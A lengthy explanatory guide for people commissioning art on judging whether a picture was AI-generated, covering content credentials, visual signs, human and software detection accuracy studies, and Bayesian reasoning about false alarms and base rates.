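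Zeke Koch, an Adobe vice president, told Creative Bloq that Content Credentials were originally meant to prove that a person had made something, by attaching a log of changes under the artist's name (*Did Adobe Fresco's new 'made by a human' tag just make it*). A detailed log would give a commissioner much more to examine than a label alone.

Artists can use Adobe's free Content Authenticity app to sign artwork with their name and links to their social media accounts, as Adobe shows in a tutorial. This helps a commissioner who worries that a stranger is selling someone else's work, because she can compare the signature with the artist's public accounts. It doesn't tell her how the picture was made, since someone could also sign a generated image with their real name.

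An outside certifier could examine sketches and working files, but would still have to trust the artist about anything those files don't show. Certification would also take money or time. McLennan writes that contests now demand a documented history of an artist's inspiration and that insurers want proof of human authorship before covering productions. Artists who can't afford approved documentation tools may be unable to get certified, even if they never use AI. McLennan also argues that such a system punishes artists who admit to using AI but can't reliably catch those who hide it.

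Before paying extra for a picture certified as made without AI, a commissioner should ask who issued the certificate and which files they examined. If the artist only ticked a box, the certificate is about as reliable as an email from the artist saying the same thing. For a €200 commission, an agreement with a refund clause is more useful than either.

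## Judging the finished picture by eye

When a file has no provenance data or watermark, the commissioner can still examine the picture itself. Suppose she commissioned a portrait of her character, a pirate captain with a gold chain across his coat. She zooms in and finds that the chain fades out under his beard. A generator could have caused that, but so could an artist who didn't finish drawing the links.

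Most people who judge pictures by eye do only a little better than guessing. Artists experienced at spotting AI do much better, but in a 2024 test even they mistook about one in five human-made works for AI.

### The signs and the reasons behind them

Accusers often start with small structural faults, such as ornaments that break or merge. An artist drawing the pirate's chain knows it has to hang from one shoulder to the other, but a generator can produce convincing links in each small area without connecting them into one chain. One accuser whom Shen and colleagues interviewed had publicly challenged an artist over a necklace whose braided chain broke off where it met a string of beads. Her post also complained that the artist had redrawn repeated ornaments instead of copying them, presumably because digital artists often draw an ornament once and paste it. VGen also suggests checking ribbons,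 knots, buckles and matching accessories, and looking for strands of hair that merge.

Contradictory light is another common sign. If the cabin has one lamp, the shadows should all fall away from it, and the highlights in the captain's eyes should match. Bellingcat's *Don't Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online* recommends the same eye test for product pictures, because two eyes facing the same way reflect the same light. The test works better for photographs than for paintings, since painters invent the light and many anime artists place eye highlights wherever they look prettiest.

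An uneven finish can mean that somebody painted over a generated picture. VGen explains that people who do this often render less well than the generator, so a repaired hand may look flatter than the sleeve beside it. But the expert artists consulted by Ha, Passananti and colleagues for *Organic or Diffused* (2024) said that detail in generated pictures was too evenly spread. Someone using VGen's test would therefore suspect an honest artist who spends hours on the captain's face and leaves the cabin wall rough, although the experts would see the same unevenness as a sign of human work.

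Some details are impossible in the medium the artist claims to have used. The experts studied six generated pictures that had fooled many other artists. In one "watercolour", white lines lay over dark quills, although watercolour is transparent and can't cover dark paint. In an "oil painting" with messy brushwork, the moon was a perfect, smooth circle. This reasoning is little help with digital art, where an artist can put white over anything. Even on paper, many watercolour painters add highlights in opaque white gouache.

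Accusers also compare a picture with the artist's earlier work. According to VGen, people usually improve in one or two areas at a time, such as anatomy or colour, while someone who starts using a generator may improve in all of them within weeks. A change of style alone is much weaker evidence, as the false accusation against Rui Araizumi showed. VGen also distrusts artists who post elaborate new work every day, though they might be posting a backlog of finished pieces.

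### Signs that have weakened and signs that never worked

Extra fingers and garbled lettering used to be the quickest signs to check. Generators now make these mistakes less often, and a dishonest artist can discard any picture that contains them and generate another. According to Ha and colleagues, some people also add imperfections in Photoshop to hide the smooth finish of a generated picture.

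Inconsistency between pictures is also a less useful sign of AI than it was. In March 2025 Bellingcat advised shoppers to compare several pictures of a product, because generators could not reliably repeat the same object. Image-editing models now often can, so a matching set of portraits of one character is no longer good evidence of a human artist.

Ha and colleagues expected knowledge of artistic media to remain useful as models improved. That is plausible, since learning how wet paint behaves takes years of practice. But their tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and a newer model may handle watercolour correctly.

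Threshold filters have never been a reliable test for AI art. The filter turns every pixel above a chosen brightness white and the rest black, and some accusers treat the resulting specks as traces of a generator. But a textured brush or JPEG compression can produce specks too. People in Shen and colleagues' study also rejected this test.

The quality of the picture is also a poor guide. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses a blogger's test from late 2024, in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures. Respondents who mainly treated technically impressive art as AI-made got 58.5% right, and those who mainly treated it as human-made got 58.7%. Those who looked for small errors or odd textures did slightly better, at about 62%.

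Respondents were more likely to think a picture was human-made if they liked it. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made only 55% of the time. The respondents who most disliked AI art were the most accurate overall, but when their favourite was AI-made, they recognised this only 20% of the time, compared with 44% for those who liked AI art most. The study can't show whether liking a picture led people to believe it was human-made or the reverse. Still, commissioners should be wary of treating their like or dislike of a picture as evidence of how it was made.

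### How people score in tests

*Organic or Diffused* remains the most useful test for commissions, because it used art and compared the public with artists. Ha and colleagues collected 280 works from 53 artists in seven styles, including anime, fantasy, sketch and watercolour. They used software to caption some of these works, then gave the captions to five image generators, which produced 350 pictures with similar subjects. They cropped out signatures, which might have revealed the human works.

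Each participant judged 20 pictures on a five-point scale from "human art (very confident)" to "AI-generated (very confident)". The researchers discarded "not sure" answers and answers about pictures the participant had seen before. The three groups were 177 paid online workers, none of them full-time artists, 3,803 professional artists who volunteered, and 13 professional artists who the team knew had experience identifying AI images.

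| Group | Correct | False alarms on human works | Misses on AI pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| Professional artists | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| Experts | 83% | 21% | 15% |

The experts' results rest on very few answers. Their percentages match 200 usable judgments, with 16 false alarms on 77 human works, so changing five of those answers would have moved their false-alarm rate by more than six points. Discarding "not sure" answers probably also made every group look better, but a commissioner still has to judge a picture she is unsure about.

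The study also included 40 pictures that people had generated with AI and then partly painted over. Participants often labelled these AI-generated too, but the makers had been open about using AI, and someone trying to deceive a client might paint over the evidence more carefully.

More recent tests on art give less encouraging results. In the test that Chen and colleagues analysed, people mistook 37% of the human works for AI and 42% of the AI pictures for human work. The blogger had chosen well-regarded human art and removed generated pictures with obvious defects, so few of the AI pictures had errors such as malformed hands.

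In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) showed 356 people six historical paintings, each next to an AI-generated counterpart, and asked which was AI-made. For two of the pairs, most people (60% and 67%) wrongly chose the human painting. If the pairs follow the order of the study's illustrations, the painting that 67% mistook for AI was Grant Wood's *American Gothic*.

Most of the other large tests used photographs, where the question is whether a camera recorded the scene. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), Lu, Huang and colleagues found that people misclassified 38.7% of images. Newer papers still cite this figure, although the AI images came from Midjourney v5. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online game whose players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes.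 They got fewer than half right when a generator had replaced only one object or area in a real photograph, which suggests that a commissioner could easily miss a small patch of generative fill.

Two newer tests show how much people's accuracy depends on which images they see. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept only the most realistic results, and people barely beat chance. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), people averaged 85% on a different set of portraits. Pavão's test is closer to what a commissioner faces, because a dishonest artist would also send only the best of several attempts.

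| Test | Pictures | Generators | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Art from the Renaissance to digital | Several, by late 2024 | 11,123 | 61% |
| Huang and colleagues | Historical paintings | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 356 | 55% |
| Lu and colleagues | Photographs | Midjourney v5 | 50 | 61% |
| Roca and colleagues | Photographs | Several, including Midjourney v6 | About 12,500 | 62% |
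| Pavão | Photographs of people | Midjourney v7 | 165 | 54% |
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | Photographs of faces | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 1,664 | 85% |

None of these tests used a generator released in 2026, and none used real commissions. A commissioner has some advantages over the participants because she knows her brief, has seen the rough painting and can look at the artist's earlier work. But she may face a better generator than they did.

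### Why experienced artists do better

The experts in *Organic or Diffused* looked for choices a human artist would have had a reason to make. They asked whether the hair grew from the head in a sensible direction, whether an artist could have applied the paint in that order, and whether a fringe would meet an eyebrow at such an awkward angle. Someone who has never painted a fringe may not notice that the angle is wrong.

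Familiarity with the style matters too. The professional artists in that study correctly judged 82% of cartoon pictures but only 66% of oil and acrylic ones. They caught 84% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL but only 62% of those from Midjourney v6. A commissioner who wants a second opinion on an anime pirate would do better to ask someone who draws anime and has seen a lot of recent generated work.

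General visual training may not help much. *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* (Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025) compared 71 people from fields such as photography, design and advertising with 90 others. The professionals recognised 62% of the AI images and the others 60%, though the professionals recognised more of the human-made stock images (83% to 75%). In Huang and colleagues' study, only participants with some art education clearly beat chance. In the test that Chen and colleagues analysed, self-described art experts did better, but still got only 67% right.

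Practice can help. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants recognised 42% of AI images at first and 56% after studying examples. They also became slightly better at recognising real ones. The benefit may fade when a new generator makes different mistakes.

### How human work comes to look generated

An artist who contributed to *Organic or Diffused* had painted a bedroom in moonlight. In the window's shadow, the latch was slightly out of position. Expert artists noticed this and judged the picture to be AI-made. When the researchers told them that a person had painted it, they attributed the error to carelessness.

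They were right that the shadow didn't match the window, and VGen lists such shadows among its signs of AI. But they wrongly assumed that a person wouldn't make that mistake. Ha and colleagues found that experts often treated errors and lower skill as evidence of AI, which makes beginners especially easy to accuse. The unnamed painter of the bedroom lost nothing because the judgment was part of an experiment, but on a paid commission, the same misplaced latch could have led to a demand for a refund.

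Highly polished work attracts suspicion for the opposite reason. People in the blogger's test who explained an answer with words such as "too perfect" or "too smooth" had judged the picture AI-made 72% of the time. The experts Ha and colleagues consulted also thought generated pictures tended to "look too clean, rendered, and detailed". But developers train generators on professional art, so an illustrator skilled at painting smooth skin and glossy armour may produce work that looks generated. Shen and colleagues' participants acknowledged that accusers had wrongly flagged some human styles for this reason.

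Unusual pictures can cause the same trouble. Of the more than 1,000 images in Roca and colleagues' game, only three fooled over 80% of players, and all three were real photographs. Only 12.6% of players were right about the hardest one, which showed American troops in Afghanistan in strange light, with helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter.

Some viewers also start out suspicious. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) began by calling 63% of images fake. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, 70% of one group and 89% of another said they leaned towards "AI-generated" when they couldn't decide. Their answers were less suspicious than that stated leaning, because at first they correctly recognised about 78% of the real images and missed more than half of the AI ones. A commissioner who has just read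 about a scandal may be more inclined to suspect AI than people in a test, since she is looking for a reason to doubt a particular artist.

### A ten-minute inspection

The commissioner can use these signs to find something worth asking the artist about. For the pirate portrait, she could do the following.

1. Open the original file at full size and take her time. People in Pavão's test spent about seven seconds on each image, and those who looked longer tended to do better.
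2. Follow the chain, belt and coat seams from end to end, then check the hands and the hairline. She should give the cabin as much attention as the captain. Many of Huang and colleagues' participants said they looked at backgrounds last, and a background is an easy place to use generative fill.
3. Find the lamp and see whether the main shadows agree with it.
4. Compare the picture with the rough painting she approved and with several of the artist's older pieces, allowing for normal improvement.
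5. Write down what looks odd and the most likely innocent explanation. If she can't point to a place in the picture, she has only a feeling and should leave it there.
6. Ask the artist privately about the one or two oddities that remain.

The commissioner might write, "I can't follow the gold chain under his beard. Where does it end, and could you show me that part in your working file?" An honest artist can answer this without defending herself against an accusation. She may open the file and show that the chain passes behind a collar, or admit that she forgot six links and paint them in. A corrected chain wouldn't show whether the artist painted the rest of the captain, so if the commissioner still has doubts, she should ask to see the sketches and layers they agreed on.

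## Running detection software, and why it fails on new image models

The commissioner who can't trace the gold chain in the pirate captain's portrait could also run the image through a detector, a program that estimates from the pixels whether an image generator made it. Unlike a watermark reader, a detector doesn't need the generator to have deliberately marked the image.

Detectors pick up statistical traces too faint for people to see. The best ones make very few mistakes on images from the generators their developers trained them on, but they do much worse on images from newer generators. A "human" result is therefore weak evidence that a picture was made without AI, and an "AI" result is only as reliable as the tool's record on similar art.

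### From pixels to a label

In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) built five detectors with the same simple design, which illustrates how such software works.

1. **Features.** A neural network that already recognises pictures turns the file into a list of numbers, called features. The best of the five detectors used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, which gives each picture 768 features. Few of them correspond to anything a person could name.
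2. **Score.** A classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results: *z = w·x + b*, where *x* is the list of features, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. During training, a program adjusts the weights until AI-made pictures tend to get a high *z* and human works a low one. The formula *p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))* then turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1. A *z* of 0 gives 0.5, and a *z* of 2 gives 0.88.
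3. **Label.** The detector calls a picture AI-made if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers tried 99 thresholds on a separate set of pictures and kept the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: AI pictures caught and human works passed. For the CLIP detector, this was 0.50.

Thakur and colleagues point out that a newsroom looking for fakes may choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while anyone judging whether an artist's work is authentic may need a very low false-alarm rate.

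A website may show the score as a percentage. If the pirate portrait gets 88%, its features resemble those of the AI pictures the detector learned from. The score is not the probability that the artist used AI, which takes more information to work out.

### The signals and why they depend on the generator

Early detectors looked for specific traces of the generating process, while later ones rely more on features learned by large vision models, according to a short history in *GenShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

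One such trace is a frequency pattern. Software can break a picture down into repeating patterns, from broad bands to fine ripples. Some older generators enlarged a small image in steps, which left a faint, regular grid that shows up as spikes in the breakdown. Diffusion models can leave similar but subtler marks. A new generator may build its pictures differently and leave a different or weaker pattern. JPEG compression, blurring and resizing can also weaken or remove the marks.

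Another signal is reconstruction error, which a method called DIRE measures by using a diffusion model to turn a picture into noise and then rebuild it. A picture generated by the same model should change little, while a human work should lose more detail. Thakur and colleagues describe DIRE as effective even on images from diffusion models it wasn't trained on. But Ha and colleagues tried six published versions on art, and none did much better than guessing. Of the best two, one flagged 99% of the human works as AI and the other missed 67% of the AI pictures. DIRE's developers had trained these versions on bedrooms, faces and a general collection of images, which may explain why they failed on paintings.

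Learned features depend most directly on the training pictures. The classifier learns whatever differences separate the AI pictures from the human ones in its training set, and a new generator's pictures may not have those differences.

Drawn art is also harder to check because many developers train detectors on photographs. Digital drawings lack the noise that a camera sensor leaves in every photo, and their lighting and shapes may be deliberately unrealistic. In *AnimeDL-2M*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that detectors trained on photographs did poorly on anime. They assembled 2.3 million anime images so that developers could train detectors on anime.

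Visible mistakes are a weak basis for detection software too. Xu and colleagues built a system that finds, describes and repairs flaws in a generated image, then checks the result and repeats the process until it finds no more. They wanted to make generated images look more realistic, but a dishonest seller could use the system to remove mistakes that might reveal an image as AI-generated.

### Five detectors and an unfamiliar generator

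Generator shift is the drop in a detector's accuracy on pictures from a newer model. To measure it, Thakur and colleagues trained their five detectors on 105,000 pictures in ten styles, from Renaissance to Surrealism, split equally among human works, Latent Diffusion pictures and Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures. They first tested the detectors on 30,000 more pictures from the same sources.

For the harder test, the researchers used 10,000 human works that the detectors hadn't seen. They used software to generate a description of each one, then used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model with a different internal design, to make a picture from the description. This kept the subjects and styles roughly the same while changing the generator. They didn't retrain the detectors or adjust their thresholds.

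| Detector, by the network that supplies its features | Balanced accuracy, familiar generators | Balanced accuracy, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | AI pictures missed, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | False alarms in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 78.3% | 43.2% | 0.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 76.4% | 44.4% | 2.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.2% | 71.6% | 52.6% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.4% | 71.3% | 53.8% | 3.7% |
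| ResNet-18 | 92.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 8.2% |

The CLIP detector wrongly flagged about 19 of the 10,000 human works but missed more than 4,300 of the generated ones. A seller could have got past it just by using a newer generator.

Given a random AI picture and a random human work, the CLIP detector still scored the AI picture higher about 97% of the time. Many of the AI pictures it missed must therefore have scored above most human works, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them. But developers need labelled pictures from the new generator to choose that threshold, and they have none until the generator comes out.

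Detection rates varied widely by style. On average, the five detectors caught 76% of the generated pictures in the style of ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints), 34% of those in the style of Realism, and fewer than 57% in each of the other eight styles. Ukiyo-e has flat colours and bold outlines, as anime often does, but the high detection rate may not carry over to anime. On two statistical measures, Stable Diffusion's ukiyo-e pictures were much further from the human originals than its pictures in other styles were, so they may have been easy to catch because they were poor imitations. Pictures from a generator that specialises in anime could be much harder to detect.

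Heat maps of the ConvNeXt detector suggest why it failed. On familiar AI pictures, the areas that raised the score most were often faces, necks and the outlines of figures. On the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures it missed most badly, the map was faint, with a few small spots near the edges. False alarms often came from faces and frame edges in paintings by humans.

The low false-alarm rate may not apply to commissions. The human works came from WikiArt, an online collection of paintings, and the ten styles are typical of museum paintings. None is current digital illustration, whose smooth shading and clean edges may look more like a generator's output. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is also no longer new. Thakur and colleagues advise treating a detector's result as a reason for further checks, not as proof.

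### Detectors and the generators of 2025 and 2026

Ding, Wang and colleagues published a much more current test in *AIGI-26* (November 2026). They collected 126,600 pictures from 26 recent generators, including GPT-Image-2, Midjourney V7 and Nano Banana 2, and matched them by subject with the same number of real images from the web.

They first ran 15 detectors as released. The best got 55% right, where guessing would get 50%. Three of them, including one published in 2026, caught at most 0.2% of the AI pictures. These three also passed more than 99% of the real images, so they would almost certainly have labelled a picture real whether an artist made it or AI generated all of it. A different threshold wouldn't have helped most of these detectors, because their scores hardly separated real images from AI ones.

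After training on 12,660 of the new pictures, a detector called AIDE rose from 50% to 87%, and the researchers' own design, MAFDNet, reached 88.5%. So the old designs were often sound, but their training pictures were out of date.

But the retrained detectors did badly on two other recent collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37. MAFDNet was the most accurate, with 70% on DailyBench and 68% on Treasure-37. Many of the new errors were false alarms, as the results for these three detectors show.

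| Retrained detector | Real images wrongly flagged, AIGI-26 | DailyBench | Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAFDNet | 10% | 26% | 47% |
| AIDE | 14% | 79% | 64% |
| LTD | 24% | 90% | 64% |

False alarms matter more to artists than misses do. In the test by Thakur and colleagues, the human works came from the same collection as the training pictures, and false alarms stayed rare. On DailyBench, the real images changed as well as the generators, and LTD flagged nine in ten of the real images. The detectors had probably learned features of one collection, such as how its files were cropped or compressed. A commissioned illustration comes from outside every such collection, so the commissioner can't assume that a detector will err in the artist's favour.

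Detectors can do better with enough resources. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with pictures from 42 generators. The organisers altered half of the test pictures with one to five changes each, such as blur, noise and compression. They measured how often a detector would rate a random AI picture as more likely to be AI-made than a random real one.

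The winning team's detector put such a pair in the right order 99.7% of the time for unaltered pictures and 97.2% for altered ones. The ninth-place team's detector managed 99.5% for unaltered pictures but 83.4% for altered ones. The organisers concluded that the problem "is not yet solved".

The winning team trained its detector on millions of images. The organisers had kept the top commercial generators out of the official training set, but the team bought its own samples from several of them, including Nano Banana Pro. Its success shows how well a detector can work when its developers keep up with new generators, but is weaker evidence of how it would handle a generator it hadn't been trained on. The contest scores also don't depend on a threshold for labelling an image AI-generated, so a commissioner can't use them to work out how many honest artists the detector would accuse.

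### Commercial tools and illustrators' work

Commercial services can add new generators to their training every few weeks, so they may not fail in the same way as released research detectors. Ha and colleagues tested three services on the same art they showed to people. The results date from 2024, and the products have since changed.

| Service, as tested in 2024 | Correct | False alarms | Misses |
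|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 98% | 0% | 3% |
| Optic (AI or Not) | 91% | 24% | 1% |
| Illuminarty | 73% | 67% | 5% |

Hive beat even the expert artists. It flagged none of the 280 human works as AI, but a tool that wrongly flags 1% of human works could also get through a sample that size without an error. Illuminarty flagged two-thirds of the human works, so whether an artist was accused of using AI could have depended on which detector her client used.

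Even Hive did worst on Adobe Firefly, then the newest of the five generators, detecting 91% of its images. The researchers suspected that Hive had been trained on too few Firefly images.

More recent studies still use these services but don't show whether they can tell if a commissioned piece was made with AI. For example, *SynCred-Bench* (2026) tested Hive, AI or Not and Sightengine on misinformation, such as fake screenshots. Good results on screenshots would be weak evidence that the services work on paintings.

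Some people ask a general chatbot instead. *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (2025) found that chatbots' success at identifying AI-made paintings depended largely on which generator made them. A chatbot also explains its answer, which can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *SynCred-Bench*, several models confidently called generated screenshots real, citing their crisp text and consistent layout, which current generators handle well.

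### Pictures that are only partly AI-made

Generative fill is much harder to detect than a fully generated picture. *AniPrO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compiled 15,000 anime pictures, of which a third were drawn by people, a third had one area filled in by AI, and a third were fully generated. Given only the image, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 97% of the fully generated pictures but only 18% of the partly generated ones. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of the human drawings.

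The researchers then had Gemini describe each picture's lighting, details, structure, lines and drawing logic before deciding. It now caught 50% of the partly generated pictures, but false alarms rose to 6%. Another model, GLM-4.5V, flagged 18% of the human drawings when given only the image and 42% when also given Gemini's descriptions. Liu and colleagues suspect that such models mistake deliberate stylisation, such as flat colour or distorted perspective, for a generator's errors. All the AI pictures came from older models (Stable Diffusion, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1), so fills from newer models may be even harder to detect.

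A detector can also miss a generated area because of how it processes the file. MAFDNet examines a square of 256 by 256 pixels from the middle of the picture. On a portrait of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, that is about 0.5% of the canvas, which might include some of the captain's coat but none of the cabin. The detectors Thakur and colleagues built shrink pictures to about 224 pixels across, which would blur the gold chain.

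Some services mark the areas of an image that they rate as likely AI-generated. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) describes this feature in Illuminarty, which can also suggest which generator was used. A highlighted area, such as a cabin wall, gives the commissioner something specific to ask about, but the highlighting comes from the same kind of software as the overall score and can be just as wrong.

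Painting over an AI-generated picture may be less effective at hiding the AI from detectors than using AI to fill in part of a human-made picture. In Ha and colleagues' test, the commercial tools scored partly repainted AI pictures much like ordinary AI pictures, although the people who repainted them weren't trying to hide the AI.

### Upscaled and protected art

Artists also use software that alters a picture without designing any of it, such as AI upscalers, which enlarge and sharpen images. Ha and colleagues ran 70 human-made images through one, and the detection scores stayed close to those for untouched human art. This is mildly reassuring for an artist who enlarges a file for print, but the images were photographs, and newer upscalers may invent more detail.

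Glaze is a filter that makes faint changes to an artwork so that image generators can't easily learn the artist's style. Many artists worry that using it will get them accused of passing off AI art as their own. In the 2024 tests, a strong Glaze setting raised Hive's false alarm rate on human art from 0% to 3% and Optic's from 24% to 34%, but lowered Illuminarty's from 67% to 57%.

Glaze did far more to disguise AI pictures, raising the share that Hive missed from 3% to 32%. The researchers thought the detectors had probably seen few glazed pictures in training, and that most of those would have been human art because the filter's users are artists. On pictures with a medium level of Glaze, expert artists missed 9% of the AI ones, compared with 21% for Hive. But they also wrongly flagged 24% of the human works as AI, compared with 4% for Hive.

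Ha and colleagues recommend combining software with expert artists. Their figures support this for glazed pictures, where Hive alone got 87% right and Hive with one expert got 93%. On ordinary pictures, adding the expert lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% and raised false alarms from zero to 8%. An expert's opinion is most useful when something about the file gives a reason to distrust the software.

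### How to run a check

Before uploading a picture to a detector, a commissioner should check that her agreement with the artist allows it. She should also decide on her method before she sees any scores, since it is tempting to keep trying websites until one confirms her suspicion.

1. Use the original file. A screenshot or a copy from social media has lost detail, and blur alone can ruin a result: in the tests by Ding and colleagues, a blur of about one pixel cut MAFDNet's accuracy from 88% to 60%. If a service accepts only smaller files, ask the artist to export one, or note how the file was reduced.
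2. Choose two or three tools from different companies. Look for ones whose makers say when they last updated them, which generators they cover and whether they have tested them on illustration. Two websites may run the same model underneath, in which case their agreement means little.
3. Test the tools on human work by the same artist. Ten pictures that she finished before 2022, or for which she has sketches and layers, make good controls. They should resemble the new picture in style, size and file format, and she should agree to the upload.
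4. Test them on a few AI pictures too. Generate these from a written description, without feeding in the artist's work, and use current models and a similar style. If a tool passes them all as human, it can't clear the commission either.
5. Treat middling scores as "not sure". Ha and colleagues did this for anything between 40% and 60%.
6. Check the whole picture before any part of it. Each extra crop is another chance of a false alarm. If a tool wrongly flags one crop in 20, four crops give it almost a one-in-five chance of flagging something, assuming the errors are independent.
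7. Write down the file name, the tool, the date and every score, including those that favour the artist. Services change without notice. Hive became harder to fool between April and June 2024, for example, so a later check may not give the same answer.

The controls matter most. If a tool gives the pirate portrait 91% but also gives three of the artist's ten older paintings more than 80%, it is probably reacting to how she paints, and the commissioner should ignore its score. If all ten score below 10%, the 91% needs an explanation. Even then, ten paintings are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about one in four on her work, and she may have changed her brushes or style since she painted them.

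## Weighing the evidence before acting on it

To calculate the chance that a flagged picture is AI-made, a commissioner needs the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of AI-made pictures among all those people check. The calculation needs only whole numbers, and the result is often much lower than she would expect.

### A thousand commissions

The table covers a hypothetical 1,000 commissions whose terms forbid generated imagery, where 100 of the delivered pictures are AI-made anyway. It shows how many pictures three checkers would flag. Two are the best and worst of the five detectors that Thakur and colleagues tried on an unfamiliar generator. The third is a viewer who is right 62% of the time on human-made and AI-made pictures alike, about as often as the players of Roca and colleagues' game.

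| Checker | AI-made pictures flagged, of 100 | Human-made pictures flagged, of 900 | Chance that a flagged picture is AI-made | Chance that an unflagged picture is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP detector (catches 56.8%, false alarms 0.19%) | 57 | 2 | 97% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-18 detector (catches 41.9%, false alarms 8.2%) | 42 | 74 | 36% | 6.6% |
| Viewer (right 62% of the time) | 62 | 342 | 15% | 6.4% |

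The viewer catches the most AI-made pictures, but about 85% of the pictures he flags are human work. When there are nine human pictures for every AI-made one, even a modest false-alarm rate means many artists are wrongly suspected. The expert artists in the 2024 test by Ha and colleagues would do better, but about 69% of the pictures they flagged would still be human work.

People often overlook how common a condition is when they interpret a test for it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a breast cancer test that finds 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but even physicians sometimes say 80%.

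The CLIP detector's 97% may not hold for digital illustration, because it depends on a false-alarm rate measured on museum paintings. If the rate on digital illustration were 5%, the detector would flag 45 honest artists instead of two, and the 97% would drop to 56%. In *REALIS* (2026), false-alarm rates ranged from under 1% for some detectors to as high as 59% for one.

A clean result is much weaker evidence than a flag from the same detector. The CLIP detector passes 43 of the AI-made pictures along with 898 human ones, so a pass lowers the chance of AI only from 10% to 4.6%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) goes further and argues that finding no sign of manipulation is not evidence of authenticity. That claim is slightly too strong for this detector but about right for one that catches almost nothing from the latest generators.

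### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule in odds form gives the same answers without the table and makes it easier to add more evidence. If 100 pictures are AI-made and 900 are not, the odds that a given picture is AI-made are 100 to 900, or 1/9.

*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio compares how often the evidence appears with AI-made pictures and with human-made ones. When a detector flags a picture, the ratio is the share of AI-made pictures it catches divided by its false-alarm rate. For the ResNet-18 detector, that is 41.9 / 8.2, or about 5.1. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 5.1 gives odds of 0.57, which is a 36% chance (0.57 / 1.57) that the picture is AI-made.

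A flag from the CLIP detector has a likelihood ratio of about 300, while the viewer's suspicion has a ratio of only 1.6. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. Forensic examiners often describe a ratio of 100 as "moderate support", according to Thompson (2023) in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*. On images as difficult as Pavão's, where people were right 54% of the time, a viewer's suspicion would raise the chance that an image is AI-generated from 10% to about 11.5%.

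When a detector does not flag a picture, the ratio is the share of AI-made pictures it misses divided by the share of human-made pictures it passes. For the CLIP detector, this is 43.2% / 99.8%, or 0.43.

If the ResNet-18 detector flags three out of ten of the artist's older paintings, its false-alarm rate on her work may be nearer 30% than 8%, which would cut the ratio from 5.1 to about 1.4.

### Why nobody knows the base rate

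The 10% base rate is an assumption. If only 2% of commissions were AI-made, the ResNet-18 detector would flag about 8 AI-made pictures and 80 human ones, so the chance that a flagged picture was AI-made would be under 10%. If 40% were AI-made, it would flag about 168 AI-made pictures and 49 human ones, and the chance would be 77%. Whether a flagged picture is probably AI-made therefore depends on the base rate.

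Nobody has measured how often commissioned artists secretly use AI, because successful deceptions stay hidden. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) has the same problem with college applicants. The study could measure false alarms on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, but its "non-AI" group still included applicants whose AI use went undetected.

Running a detector over a whole platform wouldn't establish how common AI-made pictures are there either. In the example with a 10% base rate, the ResNet-18 detector flags 116 of the 1,000 pictures. If its false-alarm rate were 11.6% instead of 8.2%, it would flag just as many on a platform with no AI-made pictures.

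The rate of AI use must differ between an artist the commissioner has hired five times and a new account with unusually low prices. She should weigh the evidence with both a low and a high estimate of that rate, and be wary of any decision that depends on which one she picks.

### Clues that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios of several clues is correct only if the clues are independent. This means that among human-made pictures, a false alarm from one clue doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely, and that the same holds for correct detections among AI-made pictures. Otherwise, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, the accuracy of the second test depends on the result of the first. The second clue's ratio then has to come from pictures that already show the first clue.

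In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran three freely available detectors on 2,000 real photographs and 2,000 AI-generated images. At least two detectors wrongly flagged 33 photographs. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected number would have been about 19. Nearly all the flags came from two detectors, whose separate ratios were about 5 and 14. Multiplying these gives about 73, but the ratio for images flagged by at least two detectors was only about 42.

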